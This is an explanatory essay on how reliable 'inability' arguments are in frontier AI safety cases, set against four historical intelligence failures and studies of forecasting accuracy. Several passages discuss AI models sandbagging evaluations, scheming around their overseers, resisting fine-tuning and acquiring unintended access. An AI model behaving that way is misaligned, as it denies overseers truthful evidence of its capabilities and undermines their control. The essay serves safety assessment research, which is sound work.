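# How reliable are "the actor cannot do it" arguments in AI safety cases

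## What an inability argument claims

An inability argument claims that an AI system is safe because the actor who would cause a given harm lacks the capability to cause it, even if nobody tries to stop them. The actor may be a person or group using the system, such as a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack, or the AI system itself. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have used the argument to explain why a model was safe enough to release.

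Inability arguments are older than AI. People who assess threats judge what an adversary can do and wants to do, and they may conclude that the adversary cannot do a particular thing. Some of these conclusions have held up and others have failed badly. With AI, the conclusion usually rests on capability evaluations, which test whether and how well a model can do a task. When the model fails the tasks, the developer infers that neither the model nor anyone using it could do something much worse. That inference needs several assumptions that test scores alone cannot establish.

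### Safety cases and the arguments in them

Developers can set the argument out in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four parts. The scope states which system, uses and period the case covers. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments break the objectives into smaller claims, which the evidence supports. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and carmakers, hospitals and builders of tall buildings have since adopted them too.

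AI developers have not settled what the safety objective should be. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and found that authors often call a system no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is or setting a numerical limit. Inability arguments have the same problem, because the claim "cannot cause serious harm" requires a definition of serious harm.

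*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk, so the diamond is safe however badly it is guarded. In a control argument, the robber could steal the diamond if he were free, but he is in jail, much as a developer might confine and monitor a model. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could take the diamond but will not, because he does not steal. A deference argument relies on the judgement of a credible adviser. In the analogy this is the head of a security firm, and for AI it is another AI system whose judgement on safety is at least as reliable as a human expert's. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four kinds in this order as systems grew more powerful.

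### The premises of the argument

For an inability argument, Clymer and colleagues require that the system be unable to cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, and even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction. A refusal of a dangerous request therefore does not establish inability, since it reveals little about what the model could do.

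Six premises support the claim. The first is that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, has worked out the strategies users or the system itself could use to cause the harm. One example is an AI system that earns money and copies itself across the internet until it has built up large financial resources.

Nobody can safely let a system try the harmful task for real, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler and chosen so that failing them suggests inability at the harmful one. For the self-copying system, the suggested proxy is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. The proxy must be necessary for the harmful strategy, or at least clearly easier than it. A failure is reassuring only if the system has no way to cause the harm that avoids the proxy task, and a system that passes may still be harmless.

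The model must then fail the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning (further training) on examples of people doing them well. The extra training matters because failing a task proves much less about a model's capability than succeeding does. A more careful prompt can raise a model's score sharply, and an advanced system might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

This assumes that the fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. Trying to get a model to show its full ability in a test is generally called elicitation. Clymer and colleagues gave four reasons why fine-tuning might fall short: the model may be able to do the task by a method that the human examples do not contain, the training run may go wrong, the examples may be too few or too alike, and a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. They also conceded that researchers did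 not yet understand well when fine-tuning works. This is a large concession, because every conclusion drawn from the tests depends on it working.

The inability also has to last for the whole deployment window, the period the safety case covers. Models can pick up abilities in use, and users can modify the models. A developer can keep testing after release, or forecast future ability from the computing power used in training. Further testing helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

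The last premise is that the red team is about as good as the real actors at finding harmful strategies. Clymer and colleagues accept that any red team will miss some. In particular, testers will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, a scaffold being the software around a model that lets it plan, keep notes, retry and act over many steps. They therefore propose a margin of safety, which is the gap in difficulty between the harmful act and the hardest task the system can manage. Testers measure it by trying the system on a graded series of easier tasks. For GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI language model, the gap was too wide for any plausible scaffold to close.

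High confidence in the argument is hard to reach because all six premises must hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a seven-part fragment of a published cyber safety case. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a reviewer had to be about 99.3% confident in every part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who is 90% sure of each of Clymer and colleagues' six premises, and treats them as independent, can be only about 53% sure (0.9⁶) that all six hold.

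Treating the premises as independent is a simplification, since a hurried testing team could undermine several of them at once. The figure rises to 90% if the doubts overlap completely and falls to 40% if they never overlap. Barrett and colleagues add that several different lines of evidence for one claim might ease the problem. A false premise removes the reason for calling the system safe, but it does not make the system dangerous.

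### A worked template for cyberattacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) fill in this outline for one kind of harm. Their top claim is that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They leave "unacceptable" to judgement because, they argue, nobody can yet connect test scores to a numerical level of risk. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which do not resemble anything seen before.

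For conventional attacks, the developer first writes risk models, each combining an actor, a kind of harm and a target. The template has seven tiers of actor, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced nation state. In its main example, the actor is a "technical non-expert", someone like a data analyst with little or no security knowledge, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks available. The harm is the discovery and exploitation of software weaknesses, and the target is critical national infrastructure such as energy or water supply.

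The worry here is uplift, which usually means how much better people do at a task with an AI than with the resources they had before. In the template, it means a jump of at least one tier. A non-expert receives uplift if the system helps them perform like an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience, but not if they become only somewhat better or attack ten times as often at the same level. Goemans and colleagues list the scale and frequency of attacks among the questions their template leaves open.

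The next step is to choose proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. One set tests discovering weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. They are easy to grade because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. Each set needs a pass mark that corresponds to the skill of a particular tier of actor. Ideally, the developer sets the mark by having real non-experts and apprentices attempt the tasks using only internet search. But volunteers may be less determined than real attackers, and a developer in a hurry to release its model has an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly. Goemans and colleagues call such weak points "defeaters" and show them in the template's argument diagram beside the claims they threaten.

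In the evaluation, a model can attempt the tasks alone or with hints from a human supervisor, or volunteers can attempt them with the model as an assistant. The template calls for more than one of these forms because a technically skilled person could build the model into an automated agent that does more than the same model does in conversation.

A score below the pass mark supports the argument only if the developer can show that the evaluation was reliable. An independent reviewer checks the results and the records of individual runs. The developer also has to rule out sandbagging and show that the testers tried hard enough. How much effort is enough depends on the actor in the risk model. Light prompting may be enough if the actor is a novice. For a capable state, the testers should supply tool access (outside resources such as a web browser), scaffolds and fine-tuning, and continue until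 further work brings little improvement. A state may still have private data that no tester has, so the template recommends setting the pass mark low enough to allow for some error.

Novel attacks do not fit this procedure, because nobody can list them in advance. The template relies instead on the developer's promises to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim of no novel risk without an argument to connect them. Also, a plan to respond to harm is not evidence that a system cannot cause it, so this half of the template is not an inability argument. And if the model is open-weight, the developer cannot take it offline in an emergency.

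Developers cannot test every combination of actor, harm and target, so the template asks them to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. The reasoning is that a system that cannot help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is sensible if difficulty runs along a single scale, but doubtful if the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for a model, or if the actor's own skill matters. An expert may supply the two or three steps that a model gets wrong and use the rest, while a novice with the same model gets nowhere. The ranking from easy to hard therefore needs its own evidence. The template does require developers to justify their selection of risk models, preferably with outside review, and notes that governments keep some methods of attack secret.

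### The person and the AI as actors

In the cyber template the actor is a person and the AI is an instrument. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, take the AI system as the actor. Their subject is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They write the risk as a product:

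P(a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it does)

A developer can argue that either the first or the last factor in the product is low. "Scheming inability" is the claim that the first factor is low because the system cannot reason about its own situation well enough to plan around its overseers. "Harm inability" is the claim that the last factor is low because the system could not do serious damage even if it schemed and nobody restrained it. The middle factor concerns the system's intentions, and Balesni and colleagues thought the science of measuring intentions was too immature to support a safety case.

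The tests have to show different things depending on whether the actor is a person or an AI. A person brings skill, money and persistence, so evaluators need to estimate what the person and model can achieve together. An AI actor is itself being tested, and a scheming one has a motive to fail on purpose (sandbagging). One way to rule out sandbagging is to show that the model cannot do the reasoning it requires, but Balesni and colleagues note that this does not work when the test measures that same reasoning. Showing that a model cannot scheme also does not rule out human misuse, because someone could deliberately train a model to plant flaws in software even if the model would never come up with the idea itself.

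Balesni and colleagues also distinguish absolute inability claims, which cover every setting in which the system might end up, from limited ones, which cover only one deployment setting. In their example, a company uses a model with superhuman powers of persuasion only to classify items and gives it no space to write out its reasoning, so the model cannot persuade anyone. A limited claim is easier to prove and may be enough for a narrow product, but it no longer holds once someone steals the model, gives it a chat window or connects it to other software.

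A limited claim like this is close to a control argument, since part of the safety comes from the setting. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish limits that a developer imposes from outside, such as a block on internet access, from limits in the model itself. External limits are less secure for capable systems. Balesni and colleagues warn that a highly autonomous system could obtain tools or access that nobody meant it to have. Google DeepMind has written a scheming inability case and cited it in the documentation of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the external reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to deploy.

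### Why developers use it, and where confidence falls

The argument is attractive because it requires no trust in anyone's intentions. If the capability is missing, it does not matter whether users are malicious, the model has acquired bad goals or the safeguards work. Developers also have more evidence to hand for it than for any other argument. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that helped to write the cyber template, describes it in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* as the argument that evaluators make implicitly whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

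Most developers tie the argument to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will need stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as if-then commitments: if a model reaches the level, the developer takes the stated measures. A developer can argue in a safety case that a model stays below every threshold, but Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must also explain why a model below the thresholds is safe.

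Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so "below the threshold" means different things at different companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 crossed the company's cyber threshold, which triggered new deployment safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same cyber exercise in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5, but triggered no step under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

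The AI Security Institute expects confidence in an inability argument to fall as scores approach a threshold. If a test may understate a model's ability by 20 points and the threshold is 60, a model that scores 10 is still well below the threshold after allowing for the error, but a model that scores 50 may be above it. The threshold may also be in the wrong place, and sandbagging becomes more plausible as models improve, so the uncertainty grows as the margin shrinks. The most capable models are already near such thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and judges current tests insufficient in general to rule out a given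 harmful capability, because the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible.

Clymer and colleagues foresaw the trend. They rated inability arguments as potentially strong but poorly suited to more powerful systems, because a system able to automate half of a large economy's intellectual work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. Other safety arguments would still depend on inability claims at that point. A developer who relies on safeguards against misuse must still claim that the model could not do serious harm on its own, and a control argument holds only if the model cannot get past the controls.

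Some safety engineers object to the whole approach. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers call a system safe because they looked for problems before release and found none, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and not because test planes fail to crash. The criticism is fair as an account of where the confidence comes from. Developers have limited means of answering it, however, because they discover a model's capabilities after training it and do not design them in one by one. Until that changes they will depend on tests, and each premise of the argument can fail in its own way:

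- The red team has identified the harmful strategies. It may have dismissed some because it assumed that no actor would accept the cost.
- Failing the proxy task implies failing at the real one. The proxy may demand something that a real attacker can do without, or the model's help may count for more in practice than on the test.
- The model fails the proxy tasks. The testers may have made too few attempts to exclude a success rate that is low but still dangerous.
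- Fine-tuning brings out the model's full ability. Other people may get more out of the same model with better methods, better data or more money.
- The failure lasts through deployment. New scaffolds, tools or further training may supply what the model lacked on the day of the test.
- The testers are as inventive as the real actors. The real actors may be more numerous, more patient and more strongly motivated.

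## Four assessments that underestimated an adversary

Some inability arguments about foreign states and armed groups failed so badly that inspectors, historians and official inquiries later identified the false premise. Four well-documented cases are the American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, foreign assessments of Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, Israel's assessment of Hamas before 7 October 2023, and the rules for handling hijackers before 11 September 2001. These cases are famous because they failed, so they can show how such judgements go wrong but not how often.

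### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and for the next four years its intelligence analysts tried to judge how soon the Soviet Union could build one. The job belonged to the Office of Reports and Estimates, the analytical branch of the young CIA. The CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, reconstructed the sequence of its forecasts:

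| Date of estimate | Earliest possible bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | none given | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Steury observes that three years of further analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate. Declassified records edited by Burr (2009) show that an American weather plane picked up radioactive traces of the test on 3 September, but on 20 September the office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

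Soviet secrecy had cut off almost all direct information, so the analysts based their forecast mainly on the supply of uranium ore, which they thought they could measure from outside. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, with a uranium content of 50% or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. A British-American trust took control of foreign sources, and export controls restricted the equipment for processing ore. British intelligence reasoned similarly and forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

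The ore shortage did handicap the Soviets, but the analysts mistakenly treated it as a limit on what they could do. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that were much poorer than the North American ones but still usable. Western analysts had no direct evidence that these deposits existed.

The analysts based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American one. Many of them had worked in the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, the stage the United States had reached in December 1942. As a worst case, they assumed that the Soviets would advance from there at the American pace. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first test, so the analysts set the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet test at January 1950,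 31 months after June 1947.

But the Soviets began with the knowledge that a bomb would work, which the Americans had had to find out. They also had spies inside the Manhattan Project, an official American account of the project published in 1945, and German scientists they had captured or recruited. The CIA believed until at least 1950 that the spying had not benefited the Soviets. Burr estimates that it saved them a year or two.

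The best evidence against the forecast came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. From December 1946, an engineer there reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which is used to make uranium metal, and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That was enough calcium to produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the analysts thought Soviet ore could yield.

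Either the ore figures were wrong or the calcium had some other explanation. In their report of June 1947, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors. But they used their ore estimate to dismiss this evidence against it, reasoning that the reserves could not support a project of that size, and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

Shipping papers from July 1947 showed that the calcium was going to a Soviet uranium plant, and the CIA's analysis of samples confirmed that it was suitable for the work. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures. In July 1948 the CIA told the president that Soviet reserves were larger than it had supposed, but it kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

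Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts with scientific training may have trusted geological surveys more than reports from secret sources. The surveys looked like hard data, but they dated from before the war. The office also gave the question little attention. It wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none dealt with the Soviet bomb alone.

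Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the mistake was an "error of a few months". The committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, then read out the mid-1953 date. The estimates gave both men some support, since the test came about ten months before the earliest possible date and nearly four years before the most probable one. The analysts had also hedged, describing forecasts of this kind in 1946 as "at best educated guesswork". But an inability argument depends on the earliest date, because it sets how long the adversary is supposed to remain unable, and every earliest date the office gave was too late.

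### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year. According to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), the inspectors saw only the parts of the site Iraq had declared, little more than a quarter of it. For years newspapers had speculated about secret work, but the agency had no hard information.

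After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered inspections of Iraq's entire nuclear programme. Thorne, who led one of the later missions, recalls that the inspectors expected to find something. Governments had passed on a suspicion that Iraq was using centrifuges to enrich uranium, which means concentrating the form of it that a bomb needs. An American intelligence paper held by the National Security Archive also lists a suspected centrifuge factory. The paper concluded that Iraq could not produce a weapon in the near term, because bombing had severely damaged or destroyed all the known facilities for recovering material from its reactor fuel. That reasoning covered only the facilities and the route that the Americans knew about.

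The first team arrived in May 1991 and found no proof of enrichment. Somebody had stripped the bombed buildings and scattered rubble from elsewhere to cover the traces of earlier work. At another site, Tarmiya, Iraq claimed to have been making transformers, but the inspectors noticed more electrical equipment than that work could explain. Soon afterwards, new intelligence pointed to electromagnetic separation, a method that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and abandoned once it had a better one. Veterans of the American programme then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, which made the site's purpose much clearer.

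Iraq twice refused to let the second team into military camps where it was keeping the equipment. During the second refusal, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with parts. In July, Iraq declared three kinds of enrichment work, including the centrifuges the inspectors had suspected, and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

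*How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the electromagnetic programme the biggest shock of the post-war inspections. Davis and Kay (1992) estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. By their figures, the whole nuclear programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, and may have used $5–10 billion worth of equipment and labour over ten years.

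Outsiders overlooked the electromagnetic route partly because it was a poor choice by their own standards. Even after the inspectors had uncovered it, some commentators called it an "obsolete process". Thorne objected that technology had moved on in the 46 years since the Americans used it, and that the method could serve a state well "providing economy is not a prime objective". Calling a method obsolete compares it with the alternatives from the standpoint of someone who can choose freely among them and cares what they cost. The electromagnetic method had worked for the United States in 1945, and it could still work after newer methods were invented.

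Thorne's account suggests that the people looking for Iraqi enrichment began with the method they would have expected a modern state to choose, though he does not record anyone formally ruling out the one Iraq used. They wrongly assumed that Iraq would take an efficient route. Thorne advised others to keep an open mind and "not discount any possibility", which is hard to do when inspectors have limited time. A more practical rule would be to keep looking for any method that would work but was discarded as too expensive.

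### Hamas before 7 October 2023

Israel had a copy of a plan by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, for a mass assault on Israeli bases and towns. The document was about 40 pages long, and its Israeli code name was "Jericho Wall". Bergman and Goldman, in *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*, reported that it circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders, and that experts judged an attack of that scale to be beyond Hamas's capabilities. Military intelligence obtained this detailed version in May 2022 and had held an earlier, more conceptual one since 2018, according to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. The army dismissed the plans over the years as unrealistic and unfeasible, according to Fabian's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*.

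The judgement had some basis. The most extreme scenario that the army's Southern Command had prepared for involved six to eight crossing points and several dozen attackers. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports that after a short war in 2021, the army concluded that it had dealt Hamas a severe blow and that a new underground barrier had almost ended infiltration. But Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, later found that officials had overestimated the border defences and that Israel had few informants in Gaza who could have corrected its picture of Hamas (Michigan Public, *What went wrong?*, 2025).

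Part of this reasoning was about Israel's defences. The claim that Hamas could not get past the barrier is a control argument, not an inability argument, so it requires evidence that the barrier works. Someone who treats it as a fact about Hamas has less reason to check the barrier.

On 7 October 2023 thousands of attackers crossed into Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. They followed the document closely.

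Israeli officials also believed that Hamas did not want a war. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes the army's summary of its investigation, which describes an incorrect assumption "that Hamas was neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Intelligence officials thought the group would rather govern Gaza than fight, and Hamas encouraged this belief through deception.

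Whether Hamas could succeed and whether it intended to attack were different questions, but the belief that it was too weak and the belief that it did not want to fight reinforced each other. Most senior officers who discussed the plan regarded it as a guide for building up forces, not as an operation that Hamas meant to carry out soon, even though Hamas was rehearsing the capture of bases and villages. The rehearsals were not alarming if Hamas had no wish to fight, and signs that it did want to fight were less alarming if it was too weak to succeed.

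In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had held a day-long exercise resembling the plan, but a colonel dismissed her concerns. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that when a non-commissioned officer from the unit argued that the plan was operational, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer called it a "completely imaginary scenario". In the last two days before the attack, Shin Bet saw 45 SIM cards come into use in Gaza. It discounted them because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time a year earlier and nothing had followed.

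In November 2025, a committee of military experts led by retired general Sami Turgeman found that army units already had high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if someone had analysed it professionally, according to Israel National News. The committee concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence.

In the weeks before the attack, the army set up red teams to test its assumptions. It later found that for years nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?" According to ynet, the teams re-examined the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. At the end of September they largely agreed with it, judging that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically. Their agreement added little support for that belief if they were working from the same information and the same idea of what a pragmatic leader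 would do.

Israel's likely response was another reason to doubt that Hamas would attack. Raad Saad, who had turned the leadership's idea into an operational plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected that response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down. Sinwar and the group's military chief, Mohammed Deif, disagreed, and Saad lost his post. He was right about the devastation. The war had killed more than 48,000 Palestinians by March 2025, according to Gaza's health ministry. An Israeli analyst could therefore have estimated the harm to Hamas correctly and still been wrong about whether its leaders would attack.

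Turgeman's committee found that the army had never adequately investigated its handling of "Jericho Wall", so the army appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to lead a panel on it. Witnesses told the panel that only two or three junior officers in military intelligence had insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Some senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had discovered the core of it in 2018. The earlier discovery was relevant because a group that spends five years developing a plan probably takes it seriously.

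Numa first spoke publicly about the work in July 2026, while the investigation was ongoing. "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," he said, according to Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (2026). He also criticised units that had expected speech-to-text software to replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture.

Witnesses who speak after a disaster have reason to make their own part in it look good. The emails and the military assessment that Bergman and Goldman examined are stronger evidence because they date from before the attack. They support the main finding that officials had the plan, doubted that Hamas could or would carry it out, and did not change their minds when an analyst saw Hamas practising it.

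### The hijackings of 11 September 2001

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a standard procedure for hijackings, the Common Strategy, which the 9/11 Commission described in its 2004 final report. Crews were to go along with the hijackers' demands, land the aircraft safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. The FAA assumed that hijackers meant to survive and wanted to bargain for something, such as asylum or the release of prisoners. In its experience, the longer a hijacking went on, the more likely it was to end peacefully.

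In August 1999 the FAA's security intelligence office listed a suicide hijacking among the operations that Osama bin Laden's network, al-Qaeda, might attempt. Its analysts judged this unlikely because the hijackers would have no chance to negotiate. They thought the main goal would be to free Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American prison, and other jailed extremists, and they assumed that hijackers would choose suicide only as a last resort.

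There was evidence against this assumption. Al-Qaeda had used suicide bombers against two American embassies in 1998 and again in 2000 against the destroyer USS Cole. In 1995, an associate of the network had told police in the Philippines that he and a partner had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. The Commission also found that planners of a military exercise had considered a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but had dropped it partly because they thought it too unrealistic.

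On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers, four of them trained as pilots, took over four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon. Nearly 3,000 people died. Crews had been instructed to cooperate with hijackers and wait, which was no protection against hijackers who did not intend to negotiate. The arrangements for military help were equally unsuitable, because planners had assumed that a hijacked aircraft would stay easy to find and that there would be time to pass a request up the chain of command.

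Passengers on the fourth aircraft learned by telephone what had happened to the others, and in about half an hour they gave up the assumption on which the official procedure depended. They fought the hijackers, and the plane crashed in a field in Pennsylvania instead of reaching its target in Washington.

The FAA had generalised correctly from the hijackings it knew about, but it mistakenly applied the pattern to a group whose members had already shown that they would die in an attack. It had judged that hijackers would not want to crash an airliner, and nobody had claimed that they were unable to. The case still matters for inability arguments because once assessors dismiss a threat as requiring too great a sacrifice from the attacker, nobody asks whether the attacker could carry it out.

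### The errors behind the failures

Four errors account for most of what went wrong.

**A false bottleneck** is a real obstacle that assessors mistake for an absolute one. Soviet ore was poor, but more effort could make up for that, and the fence around Gaza was weaker than it looked. Assessors, including AI developers who rely on proxy tasks, therefore have to ask both whether an obstacle exists and what a determined adversary would do if it never went away.

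**Assuming that one's own methods are the only ones** misled the Americans about the Soviet timetable and outsiders about Iraq's choice of technology. Expertise can make this error more likely, but it can also correct it. Manhattan Project veterans misjudged the Soviet Union by assuming its progress would resemble their own. More than forty years later, other veterans of the project helped identify the Iraqi plant because they had worked with a method everyone else had stopped thinking about. A red team is therefore less likely to make this error if it has members who know the discarded methods as well as the current ones.

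**Discounting contrary evidence** kept the analysts and officers from correcting their other mistakes. The CIA's analysts explained away the calcium because it conflicted with their ore figures, and Israeli officers explained away the exercises because they conflicted with their view of Hamas. Neither explanation was absurd, since a single odd report is often wrong. But both groups used their existing estimate to decide how much each new report should count, so no number of reports could overturn it. Assessors can guard against this by writing down in advance what observation would make them change their estimate. For an AI evaluation, that might be one success on a task that the model was supposed to be unable to do.

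In each case, assessors **misjudged what the adversary would sacrifice**. Iraq spent billions of dollars on an inefficient process, the leaders of Hamas accepted a war that one of their own planners expected to destroy them, and the hijackers gave their lives. Assessors tend to ask whether they would make the same sacrifice in the adversary's place. They could make the same mistake about people who misuse AI, who may tolerate more expense or failure than a tester would.

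These errors also weaken the remedy that Barrett and colleagues proposed for low confidence, which is to use several lines of evidence for the same claim. The CIA had geological surveys, a source inside a factory, shipping papers and aerial photographs, but gained little from this variety because the analysts used the surveys to decide how far to believe everything else. Several lines of evidence add confidence only if somebody weighs each one before knowing what the others are supposed to show.

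## How often capability assessments have been right

Disastrous estimates usually lead to inquiries, but correct ones are soon forgotten. Friedman (2014), in *Assessing estimative accuracy*, points out that American intelligence agencies study why they went wrong in prominent cases, and that these studies cannot support general conclusions about accuracy. To learn how often assessments are right, someone has to define what counts as correct and score a whole set of them, including the successes.

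Between 1955 and 1962, American intelligence agencies carried out nearly 150 "validity studies", which compared their earlier estimates with what had happened (Marchio, 2016, *How Good Is Your Batting Average?*). Most of the studies concluded that the main judgements had been sound. But they gave no percentages, and Marchio found no common standard for calling a judgement valid. The agencies were also judging their own estimates. In some cases, American policy had changed the outcome. For example, Brazil did not move to the left as forecast, partly because the United States had decided to send it economic aid.

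Abbot Smith, who helped lead the programme, later doubted that an overall score was worth having. In *On the Accuracy of National Estimates* (1969), he estimated that a full count would cover at least 25,000 judgements. He guessed that the great majority were correct, but most were background statements that probably nobody had questioned. An overall score for inability claims has the same problem. Someone who lists a thousand things a weak AI model cannot do will be right about nearly all of them, but their overall accuracy is weak evidence about the two or three claims on which a release decision depends.

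### Forecasts of who would seek nuclear weapons

The spread of nuclear weapons is a better subject for scoring, because analysts made specific forecasts about many countries and historians now know most of the outcomes. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored 199 judgements from the National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies, for 1957 to 1966. The judgements were about whether a country was seeking nuclear weapons or would do so, normally within ten years. Miller counted a judgement as correct if the analysts had put the odds above 50% and the event happened, or below 50% and it did not. Another 54 judgements were too vague to score because the analysts had written "could" or "might".

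Close to 80% of the 199 forecasts were correct, but the rate changed sharply over the decade. The analysts were right 39% of the time in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. Miller concludes that they had learned from their early failures. In an online appendix, Miller tests several other explanations and finds them weaker. For example, spy satellites came into use in 1959, but they mostly photographed countries other than those for which the forecasts improved. The forecasts had not become vaguer either.

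Inability arguments depend on negative judgements, which can be counted separately using the appendix. When the analysts expected a country not to seek the bomb, they were wrong in 17 of 116 cases, or about one in seven. They did worse when they expected a country to seek it, and were wrong in 26 of 83 cases. Answering "no" every time would have been right in 63% of cases, so the analysts' work added something, but less than the 80% figure suggests. Three of the 36 outcomes they gave no chance still happened.

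These were judgements of intention. If analysts wrongly believed that a country could not build a bomb, and it chose not to build one, their forecast still counts as correct. The error rate for claims about ability could therefore be higher or lower than one in seven.

Quick judgements are much less accurate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 answers from nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials, most of whom estimated the chance that a statement about world affairs was true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence. The survey measured intuition, and officials put more effort into real decisions, but a safety reviewer who writes "very unlikely" without a method is making much the same kind of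 judgement as the officials surveyed.

### Estimates of how far a programme had got

Alex Bollfrass compared American, British, West German and East German intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. By his calculations, summarised in Good Authority, American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European estimates were wrong half the time.

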